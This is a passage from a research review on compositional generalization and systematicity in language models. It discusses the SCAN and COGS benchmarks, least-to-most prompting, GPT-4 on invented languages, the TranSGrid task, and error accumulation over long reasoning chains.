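4. The process continues to the last part. The model writes repetitions in short form, such as "LOOK" * 2, and a script expands them.

Breaking up each command before translating it raised accuracy on SCAN's longer outputs from 16.7% to 99.7%. When the model explained each translation without first breaking up the command, accuracy was 16.2%, so writing out its reasoning was not enough. The script that expanded the short form contributed little, because the model could do the expansion itself with 99.7% accuracy. In one of the 13 remaining errors, the model correctly worked out that "run around right" needs four repetitions but then multiplied four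 by three and got nine.

The same network fails or succeeds on these commands depending on the prompt, so its weights do not prevent it from handling long outputs. But the prompt supplies much of the solution. Fourteen of its examples cover the meaning of every SCAN word, and the other eight show the order in which to apply the words. Attentive guidance also showed a network how to divide a task, but did so during training instead of in the prompt.

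*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to CFQ and COGS. A series of prompts gets the model to build a syntax tree by picking out clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases. A program uses the tree to select relevant training examples, and the model then works through increasingly complex sentences in sequence. This reached 95% on the hard CFQ splits, compared with just under 91% for the previous best system, which used a specialised architecture. On COGS it reached 99.2%.

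Structural items make up a seventh of the COGS test, so even if every error fell on them, Drozdov and colleagues' prompted model got about 94% of them right. By the same reasoning, it got at least 83% of the sentences with a prepositional phrase moved to the subject right. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts nevertheless wrote in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (2025) that no present-day model makes any progress on the harder of the two COGS tasks they studied. That may hold for models that translate the whole sentence at once, but not for a prompted model that parses it first. However, Drozdov and colleagues used the easier notation without variables, and their model could draw on everything it had learned about English syntax. Its score shows that it can use that knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model could have worked out the structure from the COGS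 data.

### GPT-4 and later models

Invented languages reduce the problem of exposure, because a model cannot have read sentences in a language that did not exist. In 2023, Lake and Baroni gave GPT-4 their instruction-learning task, on which people averaged 80.7% correct. GPT-4 averaged 58% when all the queries were in one prompt and the examples and queries were ordered from shortest output to longest, which reveals something about the length of the answers. It averaged 39% with one query per prompt, and 14% when the examples and queries were together in random order.

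The drop to 14% is stronger evidence about systematicity than the best score, because the order of the examples does not affect what the words mean. Adding five solved practice episodes to the prompt did not help either, and the best result with them was 33%. However, the prompts asked for answers without working. For single queries, Lake and Baroni capped the reply at 32 tokens, which left almost no room for intermediate steps.

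Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, remove that restriction. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (2025) asked models to write sentences that use given words in a given order. The reasoning model o1-mini followed the order considerably more often than GPT-4o-mini, but not always. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison only roughly measures what reasoning adds.

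*COGITAO* (2025) tested stronger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on puzzles that apply a sequence of transformations to objects in a grid. Both did reasonably well on familiar kinds of task and handled changes in the size of the grid or the number of objects, but their accuracy dropped steeply on new combinations of transformations. Mondorf and colleagues found a similar result for o3-mini on similar puzzles.

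In these experiments, models did much better when the prompt called a transformation "translate_up" than when it used a code such as "t1" and left them to work out the meaning from examples. Part of the failure may therefore come from learning what each transformation means, not from combining them. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tasks resembling invented languages. Models did better when familiar words kept some of their usual meaning or function than when the rules reassigned meanings extensively. A fully systematic learner would not depend on the labels, but people also find familiar names easier. Also, neither o3 nor Gemini 3 Pro is still among the strongest models.

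### What TranSGrid says the tests leave out

SCAN, COGS and the instruction-learning task are easier than many real problems because the input already contains the whole composition, and the model only has to carry it out. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue that such tests mainly require deduction, or working out the consequences of known rules. They argue that the tests leave out much of the induction needed to discover how actions interact, and much of the abduction needed to infer which actions could have produced a given result.

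In the TranSGrid task, a model receives two six-by-six boards of digits and must produce a sequence of actions that turns the first into the second. An action can shift a row or column, swap neighbouring rows or columns, or rotate a two-by-two block. Any sequence that works counts as correct.

Actions can largely cancel each other out. Suppose part of a board reads 1 2 3 above 4 5 6. Rotate the left block clockwise, then the right block clockwise, then the left block back again:

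| Step | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 2 3 | 4 5 6 |
| Left block clockwise | 4 1 3 | 5 2 6 |
| Right block clockwise | 4 2 1 | 5 6 3 |
| Left block anticlockwise | 2 6 1 | 4 5 3 |

The 4 and the 5 end where they started, and the final board does not directly show that the left block ever moved. Qi and colleagues defined twelve such patterns and built the TranSGrid test set, in which each solution uses up to three of them.

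They trained seven encoder-decoder transformers from scratch, with 0.96 to 88.43 million parameters, and did not test any large language model. The training data contained 30 million examples whose solutions had one to nine actions. The table shows the results for the largest model. The ordinary test contains new examples generated in the same way as the training data, but their solutions have up to twelve actions.

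| Test | First answer correct | Any of eight answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| TranSGrid, all | 55.3% | 61.6% |
| TranSGrid, 1–4 actions | 95.9% | 98.4% |
| TranSGrid, 5–8 actions | 54.3% | 65.2% |
| TranSGrid, 9–12 actions | 15.8% | 21.3% |
| Actions kept apart on the board | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| All but the last action supplied | 65.3% | 78.4% |

The model missed nearly half of the solutions with five to eight actions, even though these lengths are well within the training range, so length alone does not explain the errors. Preventing the actions from interfering with one another restored accuracy almost completely, which is good evidence that interactions caused much of the difficulty.

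The evidence about abduction is weaker. Qi and colleagues say that supplying most of the solution also brings accuracy back to roughly the ordinary level, but the largest model reaches that level only with eight attempts. With one attempt, it recovers ten of the 24 points it had lost. Eight attempts also help more when only one action is missing, since there are only 98 possible actions.

Whether a test of systematicity should include finding the solution depends on how systematicity is defined. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument concerned minds that can represent aRb and therefore bRa, which does not require searching for a hidden sequence of actions. A model could understand every combination of TranSGrid actions and still be poor at the search. The analysis is more convincing as a warning that high scores on SCAN or COGS are weak evidence of how a model will do on problems where it has to find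 the composition as well as carry it out.

### Long chains, checking and tools

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument that language models cannot compose over many steps. Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, each of which breaks down into a graph of small calculations. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly in only 59% of cases. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on such problems was nearly perfect on the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculation from their training data instead of following a general procedure.

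They also argued that errors accumulate. If each step is right 99% of the time and nothing corrects a mistake, a chain of 100 steps is entirely correct only 37% of the time. The prompting experiments of 2022 are consistent with this. When Zhou and colleagues had a model join the last letters of a list of words, breaking the task into steps gave 94% accuracy on lists of four words but 74% on lists of twelve.

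Newer evidence supports the first conclusion mainly for models that must answer without intermediate steps. For instance, Pruthi and colleagues found that small transformers could combine substitution tables in new orders only after learning to write out each intermediate result, and they still had trouble with unfamiliar lengths.

Current systems can often correct their mistakes, whereas the argument about accumulating errors assumes that mistakes go uncorrected. A model that can run code does not need to do multiplication itself. If a proof checker rejects an invalid step or a test suite exposes a faulty function, the model can try again. These tools allow a model that composes imperfectly to produce long results that are entirely correct, although they do not make the network itself more systematic.

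As of late 2026, language models have solved open problems in mathematics, with proofs that software has checked, and they often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A model cannot have copied the whole solution to an unsolved problem from its training data, so these results rule out the view that such networks can only repeat combinations they have already seen. Solving these problems also requires the model to work out how to combine the parts, an ability that SCAN and COGS do not test.

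Solving a problem does not show that a model is systematic in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. Systematicity means that having one ability goes with having related ones, whereas a solved problem is a single success, often selected from many attempts after a checker has discarded the failures. No one knows how many of the intermediate steps resemble passages in the training text, either. Researchers could test for systematicity by renaming the terms of a solved problem, or exchanging their roles, and seeing whether the model solves the new versions equally reliably without the checker.
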